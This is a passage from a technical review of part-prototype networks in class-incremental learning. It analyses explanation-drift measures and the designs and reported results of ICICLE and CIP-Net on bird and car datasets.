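The following invented cases use a 7 × 7 map, and the IoU uses the region above half of the map's range. In the first case, similarity is 6 at the peak and 1 in every other cell. In the next two, it is zero everywhere outside the peak.

| Change after the update | ICD | IoU | Peak moves by | Peak similarity changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every similarity falls by 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 cells | 17% |
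| A peak of 5 moves elsewhere | 0.20 | 0 | 4 cells | 0% |
| A peak of 5 fades to 1 in place | 0.08 | 1 | 0 cells | 80% |
| Two peaks of 5.0 and 4.9 exchange values | 0.004 | 1 | 4 cells | 0% |
| Colour detector becomes shape detector | 0 | 1 | 0 cells | 0% |
| Network is frozen | 0 | 1 | 0 cells | 0% |

ICD ranks the first two cases in the wrong order. A uniform fall leaves the prototype pointing at the same part, yet its ICD is five times as large as when the peak moves from the head to the background. This happens because ICD weights all 49 cells equally, while the class score and the reader's attention both depend on the peak. Moving the peak changes only two cells, by 5 each, so the ICD is 10/49, or about 0.20.

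Neither of Rymarczyk and colleagues' measures detects the fading peak. The prototype has almost stopped responding to the part it stands for, but ICD is low because only one cell changed, and IoU is perfect because the strongest cell is still the strongest. Only the change in peak similarity reveals the problem. The near tie causes the opposite error. If a photograph shows both of a bird's wings, a tiny change in similarity can move the peak from one wing to the other, and the location measure registers a large shift even though the prototype's meaning hasn't changed.

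None of the four measures detects the switch from colour to shape. Suppose the foot prototype depended on hue and hardly on shape before the update, and now depends on shape and hardly on hue, but keeps the same similarity in the same cell. The maps of the unaltered photographs are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal the switch at any threshold. A researcher would detect it by running both versions of the model on the altered copies that Nauta, Jutte and colleagues used to explain a single ProtoPNet.

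A frozen network has perfect drift scores by definition, and Rymarczyk and colleagues note that freezing preserves prototypes best. But freezing also preserves bad prototypes. The ProtoPNet with a DINOv2 backbone whose prototypes had a consistency of 1.3% would keep an IoU of 1 if nobody trained it again. Drift measures describe only whether an explanation changed, so they need to accompany a measure of whether it was good to begin with.

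### Comparing the prototypes of two networks

*Proto2Proto* (Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem, which is how to train a small part-prototype network, the student, to give the same explanations as a larger one, the teacher. The two networks have different backbones, so a distance between their prototype vectors would mean little, and the paper compares the image locations that the prototypes select. It mentions continual learning as a possible extension, and ICICLE's training penalty was inspired by *Proto2Proto*.

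The measures start from active patches. A latent patch is active if it is the closest patch in the image to at least one prototype and lies within a set distance of it. Three measures follow:

- The average number of active patches (AAP) counts them per image, and a good student's count should be close to the teacher's.
- The average Jaccard similarity (AJS) applies the IoU formula to the two networks' sets of active patches.
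- The prototype matching score (PMS) lists the patch that each prototype selects in every test image. It then pairs each student prototype with a teacher prototype so that the lists agree as well as possible overall, and averages the agreement.

Keswani and colleagues use a modified Jaccard similarity for the last of these. Under ordinary Jaccard similarity, two prototypes that select the same patch in 60 of 100 images score 0.43, because they share 60 of 140 distinct entries.

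The results on CUB show how little accuracy reveals about explanations. The teacher was a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Network | AAP | AJS | PMS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ResNet-50 | 20.24 | 1 | 1 | 79.22% |
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 18.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 78.31% |
| ResNet-34, trained to match the teacher | 19.33 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 79.89% |
| ResNet-18, trained normally | 39.77 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 75.47% |
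| ResNet-18, trained to match the teacher | 19.23 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 79.80% |

The normally trained ResNet-34 came within a point of the teacher's accuracy and had nearly as many active patches, but its prototypes were mostly active in different places. AAP is therefore a weak measure on its own. AJS scores also need to be compared with chance. On a 7 × 7 grid, two random sets with these average sizes would score about 0.24 for the ResNet-34 and 0.38 for the ResNet-18, so the normally trained students' scores of 0.30 and 0.42 are barely better than chance. The ResNet-18's higher score is largely due to its many active patches.

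Keswani and colleagues also trained the ResNet-18 with only part of their method. Pulling the student's prototype vectors towards the teacher's raised the PMS from 0.18 to 0.31. Matching the latent patches that activated the teacher's prototypes raised it to 0.61. Keeping the image features in place evidently preserves an explanation much better than keeping the prototype vectors in place, which is also why the literal reading of ICD would be a poor measure.

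These measures are risky for continual learning because AJS pools all the prototypes in a network and PMS matches prototypes before comparing them. If the cardinal's head prototype moved to the wing and its wing prototype to the head, both source patches would be wrong, but the set of active patches would be the same and AJS would be 1. PMS would also miss the swap, because it would pair the old head prototype with the new wing prototype and find perfect agreement. Matching makes sense for two networks trained separately, where nobody knows which prototypes correspond, and Keswani and colleagues note that their student may not need it. Prototypes keep their indices after an update, so a researcher should compare each one with its own earlier version.

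### What a sound study would report

No published drift measure covers all of these failures, but a combination could cover most of them. For every old prototype, a study of an update should report:

1. the change in peak similarity and the distance the peak moved;
2. the IoU of the highlighted regions, with the threshold stated;
3. where the current network finds the prototype in its source photograph, and with what similarity;
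4. how much the prototype depends on colour, shape and texture, before and after the update;
5. its consistency on annotated parts, before and after the update.

The third measurement tests the source claim most directly, and none of the measures above include it. In a ProtoPNet, the similarity between a prototype and its source patch starts at its maximum, so any loss is easy to see. Measuring it requires one stored photograph per prototype, used only for evaluation. For PIP-Net, a researcher can search the same photographs again and count how many of the prototype's original ten best patches are still in its top ten.

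The comparisons should use held-out photographs of the prototype's own species, plus any others, including those of new species, to which the prototype responds strongly in either version of the model. Later versions should be compared with the version that introduced the prototype, and the results should include the drift after the last update, not only the average across updates.

An average over prototypes also can't distinguish a few large shifts from many small ones. If 75 of the ornithologist's 1,500 old prototypes move to regions that don't overlap their old ones and the rest don't move, the mean IoU is 0.95. It can also be 0.95 if every prototype's region shifts slightly. She has 75 wrong pictures in the first case and probably none in the second. Reporting the share of prototypes with an IoU below 0.5 would distinguish the two cases.

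Some change is unavoidable even without an update, so the study should measure how far the same prototypes move when the network stays fixed and the image changes slightly. Schlinge and colleagues combine 12.5% more brightness, contrast and saturation with a small hue shift, 5% noise, light blur and JPEG compression at 90% quality. If an update moves a prototype no further than these image changes do, the drift is probably too small to matter to a reader.

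Finally, these figures should be reported alongside accuracy on the old and new classes, and the comparisons should include a frozen network. A frozen network is as stable as possible, and its accuracy on the 50 new species shows how much that stability limits learning.

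## ICICLE: separate prototypes for each task

Rymarczyk and colleagues designed ICICLE (Interpretable Class-InCremental LEarning) as a compromise between freezing the backbone and fine-tuning it. ICICLE lets the backbone change but adds a penalty meant to keep the old prototypes responding to the same parts.

### A new head over a shared backbone

ICICLE is a modified ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Two small convolutional layers and a sigmoid turn the backbone's output into latent patches of 256 numbers for birds and 128 for cars. All tasks share these layers. Each task adds its own prototype layer, with ten prototypes per class, and its own last layer. When the ornithologist's colleague adds 50 species, the network gains 500 prototypes that only those species use. The cardinal's score still comes from the same ten prototypes as before. Di Valerio and colleagues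 object that this design needs more memory with every task and prevents tasks from sharing prototypes.

The last layer gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others. Rymarczyk and colleagues dropped ProtoPNet's negative weights and the final training stage, which had made those weights strong and uneven between tasks. Running that stage properly would also require images of all classes at once, which an exemplar-free learner never has. A class score is the sum of ten similarities, so the cardinal's ten rows contain everything that enters its score.

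However, with the weights fixed at 1, the classification loss tends to weaken the explanations for old species. The loss covers all the classes learned so far, so an update on new species pushes down the scores of old ones. The cardinal's score can fall only if the similarities of its prototypes fall.

### The penalty on changed similarities

Rymarczyk and colleagues counter this with what they call interpretability regularisation. Before each new task, the training procedure saves a copy of the network. For each old prototype and new photograph, it then does the following:

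1. The saved copy computes the prototype's similarity map and marks the cell with the highest similarity.
2. The current network computes the same prototype's similarity in that cell.
3. The loss grows by the absolute difference between the two, times 0.01.

As a formula, the penalty is

L = Σ Sᵢⱼ · | old similarity in cell (i, j) − new similarity in cell (i, j) |

where S is 1 in the marked cells and 0 elsewhere. If an old wing prototype had a similarity of 3.0 with the wing of a new warbler and now has 2.2, the penalty is 0.8 before weighting.

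ICICLE penalises changes in similarity, but it also tests two alternatives. One penalises any movement of the latent patches. The other penalises any change in the distance between patch and prototype, which lets a patch move around the prototype on a sphere. The similarity penalty is looser still for patches far from the prototype. With ICICLE's similarity formula, which uses plain distance, and a small constant of 0.0001, moving a patch from distance 0.1 to 0.2 changes the similarity by 0.61, while moving it from 1.0 to 1.1 changes it by only 0.05. Distant patches can therefore adapt to the new species with little penalty.

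The table shows accuracy on the bird photographs (CUB) after four tasks, using the penalty but neither of ICICLE's other two additions.

| What the penalty holds constant | Task known | Task unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 18.2% |
| Latent patches | 50.7% | 26.1% |
| Distances | 53.5% | 23.0% |
| Similarities | 55.9% | 28.0% |

Any of the three penalties is far better than none. Rymarczyk and colleagues attribute their ranking to plasticity, since each penalty leaves the network freer to change than the one before. This fits the results when the task is known. When the task is unknown, the distance penalty does worse than the stricter penalty on latent patches, so plasticity can't be the whole explanation.

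ICICLE also varies how many cells to mark, and accuracy was highest with only one of the 49 marked. This choice is questionable for the explanations, because the penalty ignores the other 48 cells. Suppose an old prototype has a similarity of 3.0 with a wing and 0.4 with a twig. If an update leaves the wing at 3.0 and raises the twig to 4.0, the penalty is zero, even though the prototype's best match is now the twig.

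The published ablations (tests that remove or replace one component) measure accuracy but not drift. It is therefore unknown which of the three penalties keeps heat maps steadiest, or whether marking five cells would preserve many explanations while slightly reducing accuracy.

### Where new prototypes start

ProtoPNet starts its prototypes at random positions. This works badly in a sequence of tasks, probably because a new species' wing prototype should lie close to the old wing prototypes, and random placement can put it far away. ICICLE passes the new photographs through the network and keeps the half of their latent patches that most resemble an existing prototype. It then groups these patches into one cluster per new prototype and starts each prototype at the centre of its cluster.

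| Starting points for new prototypes | Task known | Task unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.9% | 28.0% |
| Patches unlike any old prototype | 59.2% | 29.0% |
| All patches | 62.6% | 29.7% |
| Patches like an old prototype | 65.4% | 33.5% |

When Rymarczyk and colleagues started from dissimilar patches, many of the new prototypes ended up on background or on vague features that also responded to images from other tasks. This makes sense, because the patches least like the prototypes of a network trained on birds are mostly sky and branches. ICICLE starts from similar patches instead, which can pass on faults that a check of the first network would have found. If some of the old prototypes respond to twigs, for example, ICICLE will start new prototypes on twigs in the new photographs.

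### Correcting the bias towards recent tasks

Even with the penalty, similarities to old prototypes fall during training, which Rymarczyk and colleagues attribute mostly to changes in the backbone. This biases the network toward new species whenever it chooses among old and new ones together. To compensate, ICICLE adds a constant to the scores of each earlier task after the last task.

The method chooses these constants using photographs from the last task, the only ones available. It raises the scores of an earlier task until its best class would beat the best new class in 10% of those photographs. For example, if a photograph's highest score is 20 for a new species and 12 for an old one, any constant above 8 reverses the decision. The procedure deliberately misclassifies some new birds, on the assumption that the same shift will correct a larger number of errors on old ones.

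In one run with four tasks, the correction changed class-incremental accuracy as follows:

| Group of species | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.8% | 23.3% |
| Second | 30.1% | 36.5% |
| Third | 43.4% | 31.4% |
| Fourth (newest) | 57.5% | 48.6% |
| Average | 33.5% | 35.0% |

The correction mainly raises accuracy on old species and lowers it on recent ones. The overall gain of 1.5 points is uncertain. Another table in the paper's supplement appears to describe the same run, since its four accuracies with the task known are identical. However, that table gives the average before correction as 34.9%. If that figure is right, the correction gained almost nothing overall, though it substantially improved accuracy on the first group.

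The constant also affects how faithful the explanation is. A cardinal's corrected score is the sum of its ten similarities plus a constant that does not depend on the photograph. Every class in a task receives the same constant, so rankings within the task do not change. But an explanation of why the model chose cardinal over a new species should list the constant separately, because it may have determined the result. The constant also raises the score without restoring the similarities that have faded.

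### How far the heat maps moved

Rymarczyk and colleagues measured the IoU of each prototype's highlighted regions on CUB with four tasks. The fourth task's prototypes have no column of their own because no later update could change them.

| Method | First group | Second group | Third group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICICLE | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.728 |
| EWC | 0.192 | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.334 |
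| LwM | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.322 | 0.325 |
| LwF | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.077 | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.151 |

The printed means match the three-two-one weighting to within about 0.001. For ICICLE, the weighting gives (3 × 0.705 + 2 × 0.753 + 0.742) / 6 = 0.727, while the plain average is 0.733. EWC's plain average would be 0.380, so the weighting lowers its mean more than ICICLE's, but ICICLE's lead is far too large to depend on the choice of average.

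Two regions of equal size share 84% of their area at an IoU of 0.728, and 26% at fine-tuning's 0.151. ICICLE's overlap is nearly as high for the first group, after three updates, as for the third, after one. This suggests the movement did not build up much over this short sequence.

Protecting a network's outputs, as LwF does, is not enough to keep its heat maps stable. The third group's heat maps overlapped their old regions less with LwF than with no protection. A class score is a sum of ten maxima, and very different sets of heat maps can produce the same sum.

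However, Rymarczyk and colleagues chose the strength of each competing method by its accuracy, which weakens the comparison. A stronger EWC penalty would resist change more, so it might well have kept the heat maps steadier at a lower accuracy. With only one setting per method, we can't tell whether ICICLE offers a better trade-off between accuracy and stability. The paper also reports IoU only for four tasks and without error margins.

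The table doesn't include freezing the backbone and old prototypes, which gives an IoU of 1 by definition. Among methods that let them change, ICICLE has the best IoU, at 0.728. Whether this lower IoU is worth accepting depends on how much accuracy the ornithologist gains.

### Accuracy against freezing and black boxes

The next table gives CUB accuracy in per cent after the last task, averaged over the groups of species. The first three columns are for task-incremental learning and the last three for class-incremental learning. PASS and FeTrIL are ordinary classifiers without part prototypes. PASS trains on altered versions of stored class means and adds a self-supervised task. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) describes FeTrIL as freezing the backbone after the first task and creating stand-ins for an old class by shifting a new class's feature vectors to the old class's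 mean.

| Method | 4 tasks, known | 10, known | 20, known | 4 tasks, unknown | 10, unknown | 20, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICICLE | 65.4 | 60.2 | 49.7 | 35.0 | 18.5 | 9.9 |
| Freezing | 56.0 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 30.9 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| LwM | 45.2 | 29.4 | 22.6 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| EWC | 44.5 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 4.6 |
| LwF | 30.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 | 21.9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.9 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
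| FeTrIL | 75.0 | 60.7 | 40.7 | 37.5 | 19.9 | 12.7 |
| PASS | 77.5 | 64.7 | 51.8 | 39.5 | 23.3 | 13.9 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 | 14.8 |

(Rymarczyk and colleagues call these figures average incremental accuracy. The term usually means an average over every stage of training, including the early stages with few classes, and on that definition one of their four-task runs would score 49.4% with the task unknown. Comparisons with later papers need care for this reason.)

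ICICLE beats every other method based on ProtoPNet in all six columns, but its lead over freezing is sometimes smaller than the uncertainty in its own average. With four tasks and the task unknown, it leads by 4.1 points, and its average has a margin of ±5.3. With 20 tasks and the task known, it leads by 4.5 points, and the margin is ±9.9. On Stanford Cars, the four-task lead is only 2.6 points (33.5% against 30.9%) but clearer, because the margins are about one point or less.

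The averages hide a large difference in who benefits. These are the four-task results by group:

| Group of species | Freezing, task known | ICICLE, task known | Freezing, task unknown | ICICLE, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.6% | 52.3% | 57.0% | 23.3% |
| Second | 46.2% | 66.3% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| Third | 51.7% | 70.9% | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Fourth (newest) | 45.5% | 72.3% | 21.3% | 48.6% |

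Freezing the backbone gives much higher accuracy on the first 50 species and lower accuracy on all the others. The backbone in this baseline had apparently learned from the first group only, since its 80.6% there equals ICICLE's accuracy right after the first task. Later species were therefore classified using features learned from those 50. The ornithologist's backbone would have learned from 150 species before freezing, so freezing would probably reduce her accuracy on the 50 new ones less than the table suggests. FeTrIL's results support this, since its backbone also stays fixed after the first task and it outperforms ICICLE in both settings with four tasks.

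Using prototypes lowers accuracy compared with PASS. When the task is known, the loss is 12 points with four tasks and 2 points with 20. When the task is unknown, it stays between 4 and 5 points. Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that some practitioners may prefer a black box with explanations added afterwards, giving up faithfulness for accuracy.

GDumb, a much cruder method, is a serious rival if the rule against storing images isn't strict. It keeps a few images of each class and trains a network on those alone. With ten images per class, it reached 57.6% with the task known and 48.8% with the task unknown, against ICICLE's 65.4% and 35.0%. (According to the supplement, GDumb won only with the task known, but the numbers show the opposite.) GDumb does nothing to keep explanations stable. Nothing makes a newly trained network reuse the previous network's prototypes, so the ornithologist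 would have to check every prototype again.

ICICLE also works with TesNet, whose prototypes people accepted most often in Davoodi and colleagues' user study. With four tasks, it reached 74.6% when the task was known and 36.2% when it was not, compared with 63.7% and 22.2% for freezing. This partly answers Javadi and colleagues' complaint that ICICLE only suits specific architectures, although TesNet is a close relative of ProtoPNet. There are no drift figures for TesNet, though they would be useful because prototypes that people can recognise are the most worth preserving.

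### An upper bound that falls with the number of tasks

Joint training, in which the network learns all the tasks together, should show how well the architecture does when nothing can be forgotten, and Rymarczyk and colleagues call it an upper bound. When the network isn't told which task a photograph belongs to, joint training's accuracy falls from 49.9% with four tasks to 14.8% with 20, even though both cases use the same photographs and 200 species.

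Neither a lack of data nor forgetting can explain this. Ordinary ProtoPNets trained on all 200 species have reached 70% to 79% in other papers. Javadi and colleagues' own network, which classifies birds by concepts named in words, averaged 67.7%, 67.2% and 67.1% with 4, 10 and 20 tasks when it could train on all earlier images. Those averages include early stages with fewer species, so their level isn't comparable with ICICLE's, but it is still relevant that they barely change as the number of tasks grows.

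The likely culprit is the division into heads. With the task known, joint training improves as the tasks get smaller, from 85.8% to 93.5%, because choosing among 10 species is easier than choosing among 50. Each head is evidently good at its own job. Any image that a network gets right among all 200 species it must also get right within its task, so the two accuracies show how many correct answers survive the comparison between heads:

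| | 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 58% | 22% | 16% |
| ICICLE | 54% | 31% | 20% |

Most correct answers are lost when one head's sum of ten similarities is compared with another's. The cluster and separation costs apply only within a task, so with 20 tasks they do not push a photograph of a cardinal away from the prototypes of the 190 species in other tasks. If the joint training also computed its classification loss separately for each task, which the paper does not specify, the scores of different heads were never on a common scale. ICICLE may keep a larger share of its correct answers than joint training does with 10 and 20 tasks because its added constants bring the heads closer to a common scale.

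ICICLE's 18.5% with ten tasks is therefore not evidence that it has nearly solved forgetting, even though it is only 1.1 points below joint training. Joint training is supposed to be an upper bound, but PASS exceeds it at 23.3%, and FeTrIL exceeds it slightly. The separate heads are themselves a problem for an ornithologist who doesn't know which batch a bird belongs to, and a better penalty on drift would not solve it.

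### What falling accuracy reveals about the old prototypes

The results with the task known give some indirect evidence of drift that the IoU table does not show. In this setting, only the classes of one task compete, and their weights are fixed at 1 and 0, so the scores depend only on the similarities between the photographs and that task's prototypes. If accuracy on the first group of classes falls after later updates, those similarities must have changed.

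In one four-task run, accuracy on the first group fell from 80.6% to 74.0%, 62.2% and then 51.4%. The last update corresponds to the ornithologist's, with 150 species learned and 50 to come. It lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on the first group, 1.9 on the second and 3.4 on the third. With ten tasks, accuracy on the first group fell from 92.0% to 66.6% after a single update and finished at 24.4%, although the network only had to choose among 20 species.

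The first group had an average IoU of 0.705 but lost more than a third of its accuracy. The heat maps stayed roughly in place, while the similarities changed enough to reverse many decisions. Fading is a plausible reason, since Rymarczyk and colleagues observed a drop in old similarities. IoU does not detect fading if it uses a threshold relative to each map. Some reversals may come from small changes between nearly tied species, since near ties are common among similar birds. A fall from 92% to 24% is hard to explain that way, so the lack of IoU results for 10 and 20 tasks is a serious gap.

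### New photographs, old explanations

The penalty is meant to preserve how old prototypes respond to old species, but it can use only photographs of new ones. This works to the extent that the new birds have similar parts. For example, a new warbler's wing lies near the old wing prototypes in latent space, so keeping its similarity to them constant also limits changes in the region around them.

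The penalty works badly for a prototype of a feature the new birds lack. Suppose the closest patch in any new photograph is at distance 1 from the prototype for red webbed feet, and an update shifts the prototype by 0.1 while the patches stay still. The prototype's similarity to the new photographs changes by at most about 0.05, so the penalty is very small. Its similarity to the source patch, which was at distance zero, falls from 9.2 to 2.4. The logarithm leaves remote patches free to adapt, but it also gives almost no protection to the distinctive prototypes that best separate an old species from its relatives.

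No published experiment directly tests how much the penalty depends on parts shared between tasks. Each dataset contains a single kind of object, so every new task has plenty of wings or wheels that resemble the old ones. A sequence that moved from songbirds to seabirds, or from birds to cars, would be a better test. A simpler test within CUB would be to sort the old prototypes by their best similarity to the new photographs. If the penalty does depend on shared parts, the prototypes with the poorest matches should drift most.

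The penalty also compares each update only with the network just before it. If a prototype loses some similarity during the second task, the lower value becomes its target for the third, and nothing restores the earlier value. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* makes a related criticism of methods that store a network's own heat maps and train later versions to match them. If the network had already started to rely on background when it produced the maps, this training reinforces that reliance. The criticism concerns other methods, but ICICLE's penalty also takes its targets from the network's own past.

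If the ornithologist has checked her prototypes and found them sound, she wants them to stay as they were. The only problem is that the reference version changes with each update. Comparing with the version she approved would fix this, but would require storing one older copy of the network for each task.

Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that ICICLE inherits the known weaknesses of part prototypes and that these designs mainly suit fine-grained recognition. They did not study how stored images would change the results, or what happens when a photograph shows a species the network never learned. They leave adding one class at a time to future work.

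ICICLE also includes no study in which people judged the explanations. It shows that the highlighted regions overlap before and after an update, but not that a person would give a prototype the same name both times. A small study could have tested this by pairing an old prototype's source patch with the best match each version of the network found in the same photograph, then asking participants which pair looked more alike. Tests on CUB's annotated body parts would have been even easier, and could have shown whether the prototypes that stayed in place were on a recognisable part to begin with.

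## CIP-Net: one pool of prototypes shared by all tasks

ICICLE gives every species ten prototypes that no other species can use. CIP-Net (Continual Interpretable Prototype-based Network), which Di Valerio and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, has one pool of prototypes for all species. A wing-bar prototype learned from the ornithologist's first 150 species can also support any of the 50 new ones. But training on the new species can change a prototype that old species still depend on.

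### A fixed pool and frozen heads

The pool consists of the output channels of a PIP-Net backbone. A ConvNeXt-tiny backbone has 768 channels, and this number never grows. As in PIP-Net, the network reduces an image to one presence score per channel. Each task adds a head of non-negative weights connecting the channels to that task's classes. CIP-Net freezes the head when the task ends but keeps updating the backbone.

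When the task is unknown, the scores from all heads compete, and newer heads tend to produce larger scores. CIP-Net corrects for this by normalising:

score = τ · (p · w) / (‖p‖ ‖w‖)

Here p is the list of presence scores, w is the list of weights for one class, and τ is a learned number called the temperature. Suppose a photograph of a cardinal has presence scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for two prototypes. The cardinal class has weights of 3 and 4, and a newly added tanager class has weights of 12 and 5. Without normalisation, the tanager scores higher, 11.7 to 5.4, only because its weights are larger. Dividing each score by the Euclidean length of that class's weight list (5 for the cardinal, 13 for the tanager) gives the cardinal 1.08 and the tanager 0.90.

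Dividing by ‖p‖ doesn't affect the ranking, because ‖p‖ is the same for every class. But it removes a useful property of PIP-Net, whose class scores all approach zero when an image contains no known part. If both presence scores in the example fell to a third of their values, CIP-Net's class scores would stay the same. However, CIP-Net ignores presence scores below 0.1 at test time, so it could still abstain when every presence score is that low. Di Valerio and colleagues have not tested whether it recognises when an image is unfamiliar.

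### Training on a new task

CIP-Net trains on each task first without labels (ten epochs on the birds), then with labels for 10 to 20 epochs. Both phases use modified versions of PIP-Net's alignment and tanh losses, plus a new stability term.

PIP-Net's alignment loss compares two altered views of a photograph directly, whereas CIP-Net's compares each view with the average of the two, a change meant to speed up training. The change also means that the loss penalizes disagreement far less. If the network assigns a patch entirely to one channel in one view and entirely to a different channel in the other, PIP-Net's loss is infinite and CIP-Net's is only 0.69. A patch spread evenly over all 768 channels gives a loss of 6.6 in both. The new loss therefore favors assigning a patch to a single channel much more than it favors agreement between views, although agreement is what keeps a channel tied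 to one visible part.

The other two losses depend on how often each task uses a prototype. For each head, roughly the most frequent quarter of the prototypes with a presence score of at least 0.5 count as important, and the rest count as rare. The tanh loss now applies only to rare prototypes and pushes each to appear at least once per batch.

The stability term protects the frequent ones. For each earlier task t it adds

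Lᵗ = (1 / |Iᵗ|) · Σ over d in Iᵗ of [ max weight of d in head t ] · ‖ f_d(now) − f_d(before) ‖

where Iᵗ is the set of frequent prototypes for task t and f_d is the feature vector of prototype d. If two protected prototypes each change by 0.1 and their largest class weights are 6 and 0.5, the first adds twelve times as much to the penalty as the second. The total is (0.6 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.325, which the training loss then multiplies by 8.

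The paper doesn't define the feature vector any further. If it contains the channel's values at every grid position, the penalty covers the whole grid, whereas ICICLE's covers a single cell. A wing prototype that started responding to twigs in the new photographs would then raise CIP-Net's penalty even if its response to wings stayed the same.

It is also unclear which old network supplies the reference. The formula has a separate network for each earlier task, but the text describes the frozen model from the previous task. The memory figures suggest a single saved copy. If so, the reference moves with every update, as in ICICLE, and small changes can accumulate.

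Frequency is a questionable guide to which prototypes need protecting. A part that only one of 50 species has can appear in about 2% of the task's photographs, so its prototype will probably count as rare, however much the model relies on it to recognize that species. Sky appears in many photographs, so a sky prototype is likely to be protected. Weighting prototypes by class weight helps only among those already on the protected list.

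The labelled phase adds the classification loss and two more terms:

- The sparsity loss pushes each new class to rely on few prototypes. It uses the Hoyer measure, which is 1 when a class has a single non-zero weight and 0 when all its weights are equal. With four prototypes, the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) score 0.59.
- The decorrelation loss penalises overlap between the weights of new classes and those of old ones, measured by squared dot products.

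The decorrelation loss works against a shared pool. Since weights are never negative, the dot product of two classes' weight vectors is zero only if the classes share no prototypes. A new warbler with the same wing bar as an old one is therefore penalised for using the same wing-bar prototype. Di Valerio and colleagues want to discourage new classes from reusing whole combinations of prototypes, but the loss also penalises sharing a single prototype. Its multiplier is small (0.005), so some sharing probably remains.

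### How much memory the shared pool saves

Di Valerio and colleagues estimate that ICICLE's prototypes add about one million parameters for four tasks, and that CIP-Net's add none because they are channels the backbone already has. The ICICLE estimate is based on prototypes of 512 numbers each. ICICLE used 256 for birds, which gives 512,000 parameters, and 128 for cars, which gives about 251,000.

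The comparison also leaves out the heads. CIP-Net needs 768 weights for every class, or about 154,000 for 200 species, whereas ICICLE's final weights are fixed at 1 and 0. Fifty more species add 128,000 numbers to ICICLE and 38,400 to CIP-Net. Both networks grow in proportion to the number of classes, but CIP-Net grows about a third as fast on the birds. This difference is small compared with the size of the backbones. ConvNeXt-tiny has about 28 million parameters, and ResNet-34, which ICICLE used, has about 21 million.

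A fixed pool might matter more to the person who inspects the prototypes. The ornithologist would have at most 768 to check for 200 species, compared with ICICLE's 2,000. But any of the 768 can take on a new use when a task is added, so she would have to recheck old prototypes as well as inspect new ones.

### Accuracy on birds and cars

These are CIP-Net's accuracies on CUB after the last task, in per cent, with its leads over ICICLE and PASS, the black-box method that did best in ICICLE's experiments. Each CIP-Net figure is an average over three runs.

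| | 4 tasks, known | 10, known | 20, known | 4 tasks, unknown | 10, unknown | 20, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-Net | 77.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Lead over ICICLE | 11.8 | 24.4 | 35.0 | 11.9 | 17.3 | 8.1 |
| Lead over PASS | −0.3 | 19.9 | 32.9 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 4.1 |

The leads on Stanford Cars are larger:

| | 4 tasks, known | 7, known | 14, known | 4 tasks, unknown | 7, unknown | 14, unknown |
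|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-Net | 86.2 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Lead over ICICLE | 20.8 | 27.6 | 34.2 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 27.3 |

When the task is known, CIP-Net's accuracy rises by 7.5 points between four and 20 tasks. Di Valerio and colleagues suggest that CIP-Net may learn more general prototypes, or recognise a wider range of patterns as tasks arrive. A simpler explanation is that classification gets easier, since the network chooses among 50 species when there are four tasks but only 10 when there are 20. Joint training in ICICLE's experiments gained a similar 7.7 points over the same range.

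Even so, CIP-Net handles long sequences much better than its rivals in this setting. The question also gets easier for ICICLE and PASS, yet ICICLE scores about 16 points lower with 20 tasks than with four, and PASS about 26 points lower. CIP-Net's prototypes evidently remain useful for distinguishing species within an old task, even after 19 updates.

Choosing between tasks is still CIP-Net's weak point. As with ICICLE, dividing the accuracy with the task unknown by the accuracy with it known gives the share of correct answers that remain correct when the heads compete. On the birds, this share is 61%, 42% and 21% with 4, 10 and 20 tasks, compared with 54%, 31% and 20% for ICICLE. The shares are nearly equal with 20 tasks, so almost all of CIP-Net's lead there comes from better decisions within tasks. On the cars, CIP-Net's share is 68%, 64% and 42%.

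An ordinary PIP-Net trained on all the data at once reaches 84.3% on the birds and 88.2% on the cars. These figures are upper bounds only for the columns where the task is unknown, and there CIP-Net falls short on the birds by 37, 49 and 66 points. When the task is known, CIP-Net reaches 84.7% with 20 tasks, but it chooses among only 10 species. The jointly trained network chose among 200, so CIP-Net has not outperformed it.

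### The backbone accounts for most of the lead

Di Valerio and colleagues took all the figures for competing methods from the ICICLE paper, where the prototype networks used ResNet-34. CIP-Net's main results use the newer ConvNeXt-tiny. The supplement adds preliminary results for CIP-Net with ResNet-34 on the bird dataset split into four tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Group of species | ICICLE, known | CIP-Net ResNet-34, known | CIP-Net ConvNeXt, known | ICICLE, unknown | CIP-Net ResNet-34, unknown | CIP-Net ConvNeXt, unknown |
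|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 74% | 83% | 23% | 24% | 25% |
| Second | 66% | 58% | 63% | 36% | 25% | 42% |
| Third | 71% | 66% | 81% | 31% | 37% | 51% |
| Fourth (newest) | 72% | 71% | 81% | 49% | 61% | 70% |
| Average | 65% | 67% | 77% | 35% | 37% | 47% |

With the same backbone, CIP-Net's lead over ICICLE shrinks from 12 points to 2 in both settings. When the task is unknown, ICICLE's average has a margin of ±5 points, so a two-point difference is weak evidence of an improvement. The supplement attributes the improvements mainly to reduced forgetting rather than backbone capacity, but changing the backbone alone adds ten points.

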